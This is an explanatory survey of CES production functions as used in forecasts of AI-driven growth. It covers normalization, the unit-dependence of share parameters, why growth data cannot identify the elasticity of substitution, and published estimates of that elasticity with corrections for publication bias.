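# CES production functions in forecasts of AI-driven growth: normalization and identification

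## CES production functions and the role of normalization

A production function is a formula for the output of a firm, an industry or a whole economy, given the quantities of its inputs, such as machines and hours of work. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function is among the most common in economics. Its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is the same at every mix of inputs.

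Economists now use CES functions to forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect output, wages and the speed of AI research. AI may make something like labor very abundant while machines, land or computing power grow more slowly, and a CES function gives the output that would result. These forecasts have two problems. The normalization problem is that some forecasts depend on the baseline, or even the units of measurement, used to calibrate the function. The identification problem is that several parameter values often fit the available data equally well but imply very different futures. Normalization is the more basic problem because it determines what the parameters mean.

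### The formula and its special cases

The elasticity of substitution between capital K and labor L, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of capital and σ is 0.5, firms raise capital per worker by about 5 percent. That is too little to offset the higher wage, so labor's share of total income rises. If σ is 2, firms raise capital per worker by about 20 percent and labor's share falls. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

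The CES formula for output Y is

Y = A[αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

A sets the overall scale. The weight α is called the share parameter, though the name is misleading. The exponent ρ is the substitution parameter, which is negative when σ is below one.

Three familiar functions are special cases. At ρ = 1, σ is infinite and the formula becomes a weighted sum, so a unit of capital replaces the same amount of labor regardless of how much of each the firm already has. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = AK^α L^(1−α), in which income shares are constant. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and the formula becomes the Leontief function, in which inputs are used in fixed proportions and the scarcer one alone determines output.

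### Pinning the function to a baseline

Suppose an economy uses capital K0 and labor L0 to produce output Y0 at a baseline date. If markets are competitive, firms pay each input its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. Differentiating the CES formula then gives capital's income share as αK^ρ/[αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]. We write π for this share at the baseline.

Now divide output at any K and L by output at the baseline. The scale A cancels, which leaves

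Y/Y0 = {[αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ] / [αK0^ρ + (1 − α)L0^ρ]}^(1/ρ).

Replace K^ρ in the numerator by K0^ρ(K/K0)^ρ, and treat L in the same way. The coefficient on (K/K0)^ρ is then exactly capital's baseline income share, and the coefficient on (L/L0)^ρ is labor's. The result is the normalized CES function:

Y/Y0 = [π(K/K0)^ρ + (1 − π)(L/L0)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Every quantity in the normalized function is a ratio or a share, so the function doesn't depend on units of measurement. The baseline inputs, output and income shares make up the normalization point. At that point, one percent more capital raises output by π percent, whatever σ is. Rutherford (1995), in *Constant Elasticity of Substitution Functions*, presents the same expression to builders of large economic models as the "calibrated share form", and recommends it because the formulas for fitting α and A directly are messy and error-prone.

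The normalized form also shows how far one abundant input can carry output. Hold capital at K0 and let labor grow without limit. If ρ is negative, (L/L0)^ρ shrinks toward zero and output approaches a ceiling:

Y/Y0 → π^(1/ρ).

With a capital share of 40 percent and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 1/0.4, or 2.5 times baseline output. The ceiling is proportional to the fixed capital stock. As output nears the ceiling, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. The table shows how strongly the result depends on σ, with capital fixed and its baseline share at 40 percent.

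| σ | ρ | Output after labor grows 1,000-fold (baseline = 1) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 15.2 | 39.1 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 32.8 | 3,815 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.1 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 262 | none |

Raising σ from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the ceiling on output almost a hundredfold but only about doubles the output from a thousandfold rise in labor. When σ is close to one, the ceiling is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any rise in labor that a forecaster would contemplate.

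### Nesting

A single σ is too rigid for an economy with more than two inputs, because it makes every pair equally substitutable. Modelers get around this by nesting: they combine some inputs in one CES bundle, then treat the bundle as an input to another CES function. Let human labor H and AI labor M form a bundle B, which works with capital:

B/B0 = [θ(M/M0)^η + (1 − θ)(H/H0)^η]^(1/η)

Y/Y0 = [π(K/K0)^ρ + (1 − π)(B/B0)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

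Here θ is AI's baseline share of spending on the bundle, and η is the substitution parameter inside it. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey 2019) proves that the baseline income share of any input in such a function is the coefficient on the input times the coefficient on each bundle that contains it. If capital earns 40 percent of income, the bundle earns the other 60 percent, and if AI earns 5 percent of what the bundle earns, its share of all income is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3 percent.

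Let the elasticity between capital and the bundle be 0.5, and the elasticity between AI and human labor be 2. A hundredfold rise in AI labor then makes the bundle 2.1 times as large and raises output by 46 percent. Unlimited AI labor raises output to the same ceiling as before, 2.5 times baseline. If the elasticity between AI and human labor is 0.5 instead, with the same baseline income shares, the bundle cannot exceed 1/0.95 times its baseline size, and unlimited AI labor raises output by only 3 percent.

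### Grams and tonnes

In the ordinary formula, α looks like an income share, and many authors read it as one. Embrey shows how wrong this reading can be with the example of a goldsmith who uses 100 grams of gold, at $40 a gram, for each month of skilled labor, at $4,000 a month. The goldsmith spends $4,000 on each, so gold's true share is one half. We can then calculate the value of α that fits these facts in the ordinary formula, first with gold measured in grams and then in tonnes.

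| σ | Share parameter, gold in grams | Share parameter, gold in tonnes | True share of gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1/101 | 10,000/10,001 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/11 | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 10/11 | 1/101 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 100/101 | 1/10,001 | 1/2 |

α equals gold's true share of spending only in the Cobb-Douglas row. In every other row it depends on σ and on the unit used to measure gold, so it does not reliably show which input the goldsmith spends more on. By the share formula, α/(1 − α) equals the ratio of spending on gold to spending on labor, multiplied by (gold/labor)^(−ρ). Changing the unit rescales the quantity of gold but leaves spending unchanged, so unless ρ is zero, a suitable unit can put α anywhere between 0 and 1. In the Leontief limit, the ordinary formula absurdly requires one gram of gold per month of labor if gold is measured in grams, and one tonne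 if it is measured in tonnes.

Embrey adds that every CES function is normalized. The ordinary formula is normalized at one unit of each input, such as one tonne of gold and one month of work, even if no one has ever produced anything with those quantities.

### Changing inputs, changing σ, changing a share parameter

None of this makes every result from an ordinary CES function suspect. What matters is what the analyst changes after fitting the function.

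**Changing an input** while holding σ fixed has the same effect on output whatever the units, because the fitted α adjusts to them. Suppose σ is 1/2 and the goldsmith's gold doubles. Output rises by a third whether gold is measured in grams, with α = 100/101, or in tonnes, with α = 1/10,001. The normalized form with π = 1/2 gives the same result. The same holds for factor-augmenting technical change, which acts like having more of one input, because it only multiplies K or L. The choice of baseline date does not matter either. Doubling the gold lowers its share to one third, and normalizing at the new quantities with that share gives the same function.

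A change of units is harmless only if α is refitted to the data. If an analyst knows that gold's share is one half and sets α = 1/2 in the ordinary CES formula, doubling the gold raises predicted output by 0.5 percent when gold is measured in grams and by almost 100 percent when it is measured in tonnes.

If σ is raised from 1/2 to 2 in the fitted function and α is left at its fitted value, the results depend on the unit used for gold. When gold is measured in grams, its implied income share at the original inputs jumps from one half to 99.9 percent, and doubling the gold almost exactly doubles output. When it is measured in tonnes, the share drops to about one in a million, and doubling the gold has no measurable effect on output. In the normalized form, with the baseline share held at one half, doubling the gold raises output by 46 percent.

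The normalized form removes the units from this comparison, but the result still depends on the baseline. At σ = 1/2, the goldsmith's function has a gold share of one half at 100 grams and one third at 200 grams. Normalizing at either point gives the same function, and moving from 100 to 400 grams raises output by a factor of 1.6. If σ is then changed to 2, normalizing at 100 grams gives a factor of 2.25 for the same move, while normalizing at 200 grams gives 1.59, slightly less than before the change. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a higher σ increases or decreases the output gain.

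**Changing a share parameter** also has an effect that depends on the normalization point, even in a Cobb-Douglas function. A modeler might represent automation by raising the exponent on capital, or in the goldsmith's case the exponent on gold, from 0.5 to 0.6. With 100 grams of gold and one month of labor, this multiplies output by 100^0.1, a rise of 58 percent. If the same gold is measured in tonnes, it multiplies output by 0.0001^0.1, a fall of 60 percent. In the normalized form, the effect at the baseline is zero, because π and 1 − π sum to one whatever π is. Away from the baseline, a higher π raises output if capital has grown more than labor since then, and lowers it if capital has grown less. The zero effect at the baseline is still an assumption, because a share parameter does not determine how much a new technology adds to output at today's inputs.

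### What normalization achieves

Normalization grew out of growth theory. *Getting Normalization Right* (Cantore and Levine, 2011) traces the CES function to Robert Solow's 1956 essay on growth and to a more general version by Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow in 1961. De Jong pointed out in 1967 that these versions treated some constants as pure numbers even though they carry units. In 1989, Olivier de La Grandville proposed the remedy that economists adopted. He fixed three baseline values: capital per worker, output per worker, and the marginal rate of substitution, which in a competitive market is the wage divided by the rental price of capital. Capital per worker and the marginal rate of substitution determine capital's income share, so his procedure yields the normalized function above.

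De La Grandville and Klump (2000), in *Economic Growth and the Elasticity of Substitution*, used normalization to compare economies that start alike and differ only in σ. Their central theorem, as restated by Irmen and Klump (2007) in *Factor Substitution, Income Distribution, and Growth in a Generalized Neoclassical Model*, is that a higher σ gives higher output per worker at every capital-labor ratio except the baseline. This follows because normalized output is a weighted power mean of K/K0 and L/L0, and a power mean of unequal numbers rises with its exponent. In Solow's growth model, where people save a constant fraction of all income, a higher σ also brings faster growth and a higher long-run income. De La Grandville had called σ "a measure of the efficiency of the productive system".

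The growth result proved less general than the theorem about output. Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou (2001) showed that it can reverse in Peter Diamond's overlapping-generations model, where young workers save out of wages. In that model, when capital and labor are relatively substitutable, countries with a higher σ have lower income per head and slower growth. Irmen and Klump attribute the conflict to the distribution of income. Once capital per worker has risen above its baseline, a higher σ shifts income from wages to capital, and if only wage earners save, total saving can fall. They find that the positive effect of a higher σ holds whenever people save at least as large a fraction of capital income as of wages.

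Cantore and Levine regard normalization as a requirement for any comparison across values of σ. They liken the share parameter to the constant in Newton's law of gravitation, whose numerical value depends on the units of mass and distance. The share parameter's units also change with σ, so a comparison that holds its number fixed while σ varies is not meaningful. Their own method keeps the ordinary formula but recalculates its weights from the income shares each time σ changes, and they show that for production functions this is equivalent to normalizing. They call the earlier estimates by Arrow and his co-authors, a share parameter of 0.481 and a σ of about 0.57, perfectly valid for labor in person-years and capital in millions of 1939 dollars.

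Temple (2012), in *The calibration of CES production functions*, accepts normalization as a simple way to choose parameters when the necessary data exist. He objects to some other uses, especially the claim that it isolates the theoretical effect of varying σ. The goldsmith example, with baselines of 100 and 200 grams, supports his objection. So does Irmen and Klump's observation that a long-run steady state used as the baseline cannot, by definition, depend on σ. Long-run income rises with σ in de La Grandville and Klump's analysis because they put the baseline at the start of the growth path.

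The two positions are compatible, and which matters more depends on why σ varies. A forecaster who observes today's inputs, output and income shares but does not know σ wants to compare the functions that agree with those observations, so today's economy is the right normalization point and the rows of the ceiling table are a fair comparison. If the question is instead what would happen if technology made inputs more substitutable, or why one country grew faster than another, no such observations determine the normalization point. The answer then depends on the assumption that output and income shares at one chosen point would have stayed the same.

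Normalization adds no information about σ. It fixes the level and slope of the production function at one point, while σ governs the curvature, so functions with any value of σ can share that point and slope. Its benefit in statistical work is more modest: it lets researchers set the parameter π from data. Stewart, in *Normalized CES Supply Systems*, re-estimated a normalized model of the United States from 1953 to 1998, in which π should roughly match capital's average share of factor payments, 0.224 in that sample. A researcher who has trouble estimating the model can therefore set π to the observed average and estimate only the remaining parameters. Estimating σ still requires data on how inputs and prices moved over time and assumptions about technical change, because Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that the time series alone are compatible with any elasticity.

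## Why growth data do not identify the elasticity on their own

Historical data on capital, labor, output, wages and the rental price of capital cannot determine σ on their own, because technology changes at the same time. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) showed in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that these data determine neither σ nor the bias of technical change. In a passage that Stewart quotes, they conclude that the same data could have come from a production function with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points".

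Each year's figures give the level and slope of that year's production function at one point, but not its curvature. The next year adds a second point, but if technology has changed, that point lies on a different function. A change in the ratio of wages to the rental price therefore combines the effect of moving along the old function, which depends on σ, with the effect of shifting to the new one. The bias of technical change is the part of the shift that would change relative marginal products even if inputs stayed the same.

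### One history, many elasticities

Let E_K and E_L be the efficiency of capital and of labor, both equal to one at the baseline. Factor-augmenting technical change raises one or both of them. The normalized CES function then gives

capital income / labor income = [π/(1 − π)] × [(E_K K/K0) / (E_L L/L0)]^ρ.

This ratio grows at the rate ρ(g + b) a year, where g is the growth rate of capital per worker and b is the growth rate of E_K minus that of E_L. An economist can observe g and the growth of the ratio, but not ρ or b, which leaves one equation with two unknowns.

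Suppose capital per worker grows 2 percent a year and the income ratio rises 0.5 percent a year. These figures are consistent with σ = 0.67 (ρ = −0.5) if b is −3 percent, because −0.5 × (2 − 3) = 0.5. They are also consistent with σ = 1.33 (ρ = 0.25) if b is zero, because 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Data on output do not identify σ. Output per worker grows by capital's income share times the growth of effective capital per worker (g plus the growth of E_K), plus labor's share times the growth of E_L. Suppose capital's share is 40 percent and output per worker grows 2.6 percent a year. With σ at 0.67, labor efficiency must grow 3 percent a year while capital efficiency stays constant (Harrod-neutral progress). With σ at 1.33, both must grow 1.8 percent a year (Hicks-neutral progress). Both patterns are standard assumptions in growth theory.

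The table gives the efficiency growth that fits these figures for several values of σ. The last column shows what happens if capital per worker then rises 1,000-fold with technology fixed.

| σ | Growth of E_K (% a year) | Growth of E_L (% a year) | Output per worker after a 1,000-fold rise in capital per worker (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
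| 0.9 | −2.1 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 66 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 176 |

The table has no row for σ = 1 because a Cobb-Douglas function with fixed exponents keeps the income ratio constant. It could fit these figures only if the exponents changed over time.

If efficiency grows at constant rates, output in the two rows eventually differs, because capital's share rises over time and this affects output growth differently in each case. After 50 years, output per worker is 3.61 times its initial level with σ at 0.67 and 3.78 times with σ at 1.33, a gap of about 5 percent. A researcher who knew that the rates were constant could use the gap to choose between the two values of σ. But if Hicks-neutral progress slowed gradually from 1.8 to 1.6 percent a year over the 50 years, the gap would vanish, and the two economies would have the same inputs, output and prices in every year.

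The estimated elasticity depends heavily on what an economist assumes about technical change. If an economist assumes Hicks neutrality, b is zero. Because capital per worker has grown for a long time while income shares have stayed roughly stable, ρ must then be close to zero and σ close to one. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, credit Pol Antràs with this explanation of an influential 1976 estimate by Ernst Berndt, which had persuaded many economists that the US production function was Cobb-Douglas.

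If progress is instead Harrod-neutral and the economy is on a balanced growth path, capital per worker grows at the same rate as labor efficiency, so g + b is zero and the income ratio is constant whatever the value of σ. Any estimate of σ must then come from short-run departures from the trend, and Klump and colleagues caution that these may partly reflect how slowly firms adjust.

There are two ways around the theorem. One is to find changes in factor prices that are independent of the bias of technical change, such as a tax that raises the cost of capital without affecting technology. Oberfield and Raval treat this independence as the requirement for identification. The other is to keep the national time series and restrict how efficiency can grow.

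### Three equations and a smooth path for efficiency

Klump, McAdam and Willman took the second route in the 2004 working paper and the 2007 article based on it. They jointly estimated equations for labor's share of income, capital's share and output per worker. All three equations use the same σ and the same efficiency paths, so a value of σ that fits the income shares must also fit output. Earlier researchers had often estimated only one of these equations.

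They put the normalization point at the sample averages of inputs and output. A CES function does not turn average inputs into exactly average output unless it is Cobb-Douglas, so they added a constant to absorb the discrepancy. They also allowed for a constant markup of prices over costs, which they estimated at about 4 percent.

The crucial restriction concerns technical change. The efficiency of each factor grows at the rate

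γ(t/t̄)^(λ − 1),

where t is time and t̄ is its average over the sample. The parameter γ is the growth rate at that midpoint, and λ determines how the rate changes. Growth is constant if λ is one, slows toward zero if λ is below one, and accelerates if λ is above one. Capital and labor each have their own γ and λ, so four numbers describe all technical change in the United States from 1953 to 1998. Without the restriction, a researcher could pick any σ other than one and then choose E_K and E_L in each of the 46 years to match output and the income ratio exactly.

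Once efficiency is restricted to smooth paths, the output equation provides information about σ. Unless σ is one, a difference between the growth rates of E_K and E_L bends the path of output over time, and the direction and size of the bend depend on σ. The 5 percent gap in the example above is such a bend.

When Klump and colleagues held the growth rates of labor and capital efficiency constant, the best-fitting σ was close to one, but with labor efficiency falling rapidly and capital efficiency rising rapidly. When they let the growth rates change over time, the best-fitting σ was about 0.6, with labor efficiency growing at a slightly declining rate and growth in capital efficiency fading. The estimate of σ in the 2007 article was 0.556, with a standard error of 0.018.

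### Two peaks in the likelihood

That standard error describes uncertainty around one solution, and the model has others. Stewart re-estimated the model on the same data with different software and mapped the log-likelihood, a measure of how well each set of parameter values fits the data. His best estimate of σ was 0.546, with a log-likelihood of 253.27. He found a second peak at 0.987, with a log-likelihood of 253.03, so the data are only about 1.3 times as probable under the first set of parameters as under the second.

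He also imposed various restrictions on efficiency growth:

| Assumption about efficiency growth | σ at the best fit | Log-likelihood | Other peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate γ and λ for each factor | 0.546 | 253.3 | 0.987 |
| Separate γ, common λ | 0.554 | 252.1 | none |
| Separate constant rates | 0.998 | 250.6 | 0.509, 1.044 |
| Hicks-neutral, rate can change | 0.528 | 245.7 | none |
| Labor-augmenting only, rate can change | 0.885 | 236.2 | none |
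| Hicks-neutral, constant rate | 0.826 | 215.0 | none |

The peaks near one arise because the model has a singularity at σ = 1. At exactly one, ρ is zero and a bias in technical change has no effect on income shares, so E_K and E_L cannot be identified separately. Just below one, ρ is tiny, but a very large bias can still affect output enough to fit the data, because its effect on the path of output is roughly proportional to ρ times the bias squared. At the 0.987 peak, where ρ is about −0.014, estimated capital efficiency grows 11.7 percent a year at the sample midpoint while labor efficiency falls 1.6 percent. When Stewart set σ to exactly one, the log-likelihood dropped to 235.9, which decisively rejects that value.

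Stewart concludes that researchers should distrust peaks close to one and check them by estimating the Cobb-Douglas model directly. This is sensible, but rejecting σ = 1 does not by itself rule out 0.987, which fits almost as well as 0.546. The better reason to discard 0.987 is that its efficiency growth rates are implausible, and so imprecise that all of them are within one standard error of zero. That reason rests on an economic judgment about technical change, and the theorem implies that researchers cannot avoid making some judgment of this kind.

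The judgment matters even more with constant growth rates, where the log-likelihood is 24 points higher at the 0.998 peak than at the 0.509 peak. An economist who discards the higher peak rejects a much better fit. Stewart's case for a σ of about 0.55 therefore depends on letting efficiency growth slow down over the sample. Statistical tests support that choice over most of the simpler alternatives, but they compare only paths within the same smooth family.

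### Tests on simulated economies

In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) tested the approach with a Monte Carlo experiment. In such an experiment, researchers generate many artificial datasets from a model with known parameters and check whether an estimation method recovers those parameters.

Luoma and Luoto (2011) reuse the design in *A Critique of the System Estimation Approach of Normalized CES Production Functions* and describe its steps. Capital and labor drift upward with random shocks each year. The efficiency of each factor grows at a constant trend rate, also with shocks. A CES function with a chosen σ converts these into output, and wages and the rental price of capital equal the marginal products times a random error. Observed output is the sum of the payments to capital and labor, so the artificial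 national accounts add up. Luoma and Luoto then estimate σ and the growth rates from the observed series alone, and repeat the procedure on new random draws.

The 2010 article found that estimating the production function jointly with the equations for factor prices recovered σ and the bias of technical change more reliably than any single equation did, especially with normalization. It presents this result as a challenge to the common view that σ and the bias cannot feasibly be identified together. The result does not contradict the theorem, because the method restricts the form of technical change and was tested on simulated economies that obey the same kind of restriction.

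In a follow-up, *Production technology estimates and balanced growth*, León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman tested what happens when the restriction is wrong. They simulated 5,000 histories of 50 years for each combination of parameters, with a true σ of 0.5, 0.9 or 1.3. When the estimator assumed the right form of technical change, the median estimate was very close to the truth. Wrong assumptions about its form always made the median too high when the true σ was 0.5 or 0.9, and most of them pulled it down toward one when the true σ was 1.3. With a true σ of 0.9, even the estimator that allowed both kinds of efficiency growth produced a second cluster of estimates around one.

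The researchers gave the method an advantage in these simulations by starting each search for the best fit at the true parameter values, which no one knows when working with real data. When the likelihood has several peaks, a search that starts elsewhere may end at the wrong one.

León-Ledesma and colleagues then applied the method to US data for 1952–2009, with a separate constant growth rate for each kind of efficiency. Their estimates of σ ran from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the statistical technique. When they assumed Hicks neutrality or only capital-augmenting progress, the estimate was indistinguishable from one. All these versions fitted output almost equally well and differed mainly in how they fitted wages. They rejected the simpler forms of technical change in statistical tests and report that the choice of starting values made practically no difference. With constant growth rates,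 Stewart's best-fitting σ for 1953–1998 was instead close to one.

Luoma and Luoto object that the usual estimator treats output as unrelated to the random errors in the equations for wages and the rental price. Output is an explanatory variable in those equations, but observed output is also the sum of factor payments, so an error in either price changes it. In 1,000 simulated samples for each set of parameters, an estimator that ignored this connection gave average estimates of 0.55 to 0.57 when the true σ was 0.5, and 0.35 to 0.41 when it was 0.2. Their Bayesian method, which models the connection, gave 0.50 to 0.51 when the true σ was 0.5. If the bias is similar in real data, an estimate of 0.55 would correspond to a true σ of about 0.5. Different assumptions about efficiency growth change the estimate by much more than this correction.

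Their simulations also show that the data become much less informative as σ approaches one, the Cobb-Douglas case. The estimated growth rate of capital efficiency typically varied across samples by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points when the true σ was 0.5, and by 1.2 to 1.5 points when it was 0.9, even though they had assumed in advance that very high growth rates were unlikely. They recommend against using the system when the estimate of σ is close to one.

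The restrictions make it possible to estimate σ, and within a fairly narrow range. If efficiency in the postwar United States followed smooth trends, and if economists set aside the solutions next to one, σ was probably between 0.4 and 0.7. The assumption of smooth trends is the weak part. A wave of automation that raised the efficiency of capital for a decade and then faded would violate it, and the estimator would attribute some of the wave's effect on income shares to σ. A standard error of 0.02 does not include this risk.

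### Elasticities that vary

All these estimates also assume that σ is the same at every ratio of capital to labor. At 2 percent a year, capital per worker rises only 2.5-fold in 46 years, so using the estimate to forecast the effects of a 1,000-fold rise means extrapolating far beyond the data.

Growiec and Mućk (2015) generalized the normalized function so that the elasticity can change with income shares or with the ratio of capital to labor or output, and estimated it on postwar US data with a three-equation system. More recently, Del Río and Rebelo, in *Normalizing VES production functions*, extended the system of Klump, McAdam and Willman to another family of functions with a variable elasticity of substitution (VES). With capital k and labor l measured in efficiency units relative to the baseline, output relative to the baseline is

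y = [β₁k^ψ + β₂k^(υψ)l^((1 − υ)ψ) + β₃l^ψ]^(1/ψ).

If β₂ is zero, this is an ordinary CES function. Otherwise, different sets of parameters can produce the same outcomes, and fixing the baseline income shares is not enough to choose among them. Del Río and Rebelo therefore also fix σ at the baseline, and suggest taking its value from a CES estimate. The data can then identify υ and ψ, which govern how the elasticity changes, but only locally and conditional on the chosen σ, so any error in the CES estimate carries over. They present no estimates or simulations, and warn that the extra flexibility may leave the parameters weakly identified.

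The freedom they add matters a great deal for large extrapolations. Take two members of their family, with labor fixed at its baseline:

y = 1/(0.25k^−1 + 0.75k^−0.2)

y = 1/(0.571k^−0.7 + 0.429).

Both production functions have a capital share of 40 percent and an elasticity σ of 0.67 at the baseline. In the first, the elasticity rises toward one as capital accumulates, so output has no ceiling, and a 1,000-fold rise in capital multiplies output by 5.3. In the second, the elasticity falls toward 0.59, and the same rise in capital multiplies output by 2.3, which is almost the maximum possible with any amount of capital. The CES function with the same baseline gives a multiple of 2.7.

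## Published estimates of the elasticity and what they measure

Hundreds of researchers have estimated σ, using different data, equations and assumptions about technical change. In the meta-analysis *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor from 121 published studies. They examined why the estimates differ and whether researchers tended to leave certain results out. The mean is 0.9 when each study has equal weight, which seems close enough to one to justify the Cobb-Douglas function. Gechert and colleagues put the mean at 0.5 after correcting for selective publication, and at 0.3 after also favoring the methods they consider best.

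### How publication bias is detected

A negative elasticity makes little economic sense, so a researcher who obtains one will usually try another specification. Researchers have no similar limit for recognizing estimates that are too high. If the true σ is 0.5, a noisy dataset may yield −0.3 or 1.3 by chance. When researchers discard the −0.3 and publish the 1.3, the average published estimate exceeds the true value.

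Selection of this kind leaves a trace in the standard errors. Without it, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the precise ones. With it, imprecise estimates are too high on average, because the low ones are missing. Gechert and colleagues therefore fitted the line

estimate = σ₀ + γ × (standard error of the estimate).

The intercept σ₀ is the predicted estimate when the standard error is zero, where selection cannot affect it. The fitted intercept is 0.49 and the slope is 0.88, so an estimate with a standard error of 0.5 is 0.93 on average. Four methods that do not assume a straight line gave corrected means between 0.43 and 0.55.

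They also looked at t-statistics, each of which is an estimate divided by its standard error. Economists conventionally call a result statistically significant when its t-statistic exceeds 1.96. In a narrow band around that threshold, 30 estimates lay above it and 9 below, although chance alone would produce a roughly even split.

One objection is that some methods may produce both larger standard errors and larger elasticities for legitimate reasons. To allow for this, Gechert and colleagues used only the variation in standard errors that comes from sample size. The corrected mean fell further, to 0.28.

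### Differences between methods

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from research design. Estimates based only on how firms' demand for labor responds to wages are about 0.28 higher than those based on how demand for capital responds to its rental price. Comparisons across industries give values about 0.19 lower than comparisons across countries or states, where differences in technology are harder to separate from differences in prices. Gechert and colleagues combined the design choices they prefer into a "best-practice" estimate of 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60. With country-level variation instead, the estimate is 0.50. The figure of 0.3 is therefore much less certain than the finding that σ is below one.

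Studies that normalize the production function report elasticities about 0.28 lower than studies that do not. Normalization does not change which functions can be fitted, so the gap needs another explanation. The small fraction of studies that normalize may share other features that lower their estimates. Fixing the share parameter from data may also help the estimation avoid false solutions near an elasticity of one.

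Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technical change have little systematic effect on reported elasticities. Stewart found large effects when varying these assumptions on a single dataset, as did León-Ledesma and colleagues. These single-dataset comparisons are more informative, because differences in data and method between studies can hide the effect in a meta-analysis. Averaging estimates also can't get around the impossibility theorem of Diamond and colleagues, because if many studies make the same wrong assumption about technology, their mean is wrong too. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-analysis can only solve problems that at least one earlier study has addressed.

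Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analyzed 77 studies of the United States alone and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. They too reject the Cobb-Douglas function, but the upper part of their range allows much more substitution than a σ of 0.3 or 0.5.

### Why correction can also raise σ

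The same preference for large, significant results affects research on different types of workers, but there correcting for it raises the estimate of σ. Labor economists usually regress the logarithm of relative wages on the logarithm of relative labor supply, and the coefficient is −1/σ. If they favor coefficients that are large in magnitude, published estimates overstate 1/σ and understate σ.

*Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024) examines published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which economists commonly set at about 1.5. After correcting for these biases, the paper reports an implied mean of 4, with a lower bound of 2.

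A second bias, attenuation bias, works in the other direction. Errors in measuring relative labor supply pull the regression coefficient toward zero. Since the coefficient is an inverse elasticity, this makes the estimate of σ too large. Havranek and colleagues find both biases, but publication bias dominates.

Their earlier working paper, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used 729 estimates from 76 studies and analyzed σ itself, inverting the regression coefficients where necessary. Correcting for publication bias lowered the mean from 1.9 to about 1, and their preferred values for the United States were 0.6 to 0.9.

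Inverting estimates of 1/σ to obtain σ can create the appearance of publication bias where none exists. Suppose two studies estimate 1/σ as 0.5 and 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.1. The implied elasticities are 2 and 4, with approximate standard errors of 0.4 and 1.6. The larger elasticity has the larger standard error even though no results were suppressed. The usual correction takes the intercept of a line through these two points, which is 1.33, below both estimates. This is a good reason to prefer the published analysis. However, a forecaster who relied on the working paper in 2021 would have treated skilled and unskilled workers as gross complements, whereas the published version implies that they are strong substitutes.

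Kantova, Havranek and colleagues (2026), in *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor*, analyzed 1,091 estimates of −1/σ from 41 studies and found that correcting for bias raises the implied elasticity from about 13 to 22. They excluded directly reported elasticities, partly because inverting them can violate the assumptions of the bias tests. At the corrected elasticity, a 10 percent rise in immigrant labor relative to native labor lowers immigrants' relative wages by 0.45 percent instead of 0.77 percent. Studies that divide the labor market into more and narrower groups of workers find higher elasticities. Kantova and colleagues' best-practice estimates are about 17 for regional models and 8 for national ones.

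### From plants to an economy, and across countries

The level of aggregation matters for capital and labor as well. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, built an aggregate elasticity for US manufacturing from plant-level data. They first estimated how plants' use of capital and labor varies with local wages, then added the effect of customers switching between plants. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on labor must raise their prices more, so they lose sales to plants that rely more on capital. The sector therefore becomes more capital-intensive even if no plant changes its methods.

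In a simplified version without materials, the aggregate elasticity is

σ_aggregate = (1 − χ)σ_plant + χε.

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to differences in plants' prices. The weight χ is the variance of capital's cost share across plants, divided by π(1 − π), where π is capital's overall share. Suppose σ is 0.4 within each plant and ε is 4. If half of all costs arise in plants with a capital share of 30 percent and half in plants with a share of 50 percent, χ is 0.04 and the aggregate elasticity is 0.55. If the shares are 20 and 60 percent, χ is 0.17 and the aggregate elasticity is 1.0. An elasticity measured inside firms can therefore be far below the economy-wide elasticity. Oberfield and Raval estimate that the aggregate elasticity for US manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7.

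In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) used national trends to estimate σ at about 1.3. Labor's share of income fell in many countries while machines and other investment goods became cheaper, and it tended to fall more where their prices fell faster. If cheaper capital caused the decline, σ must exceed one.

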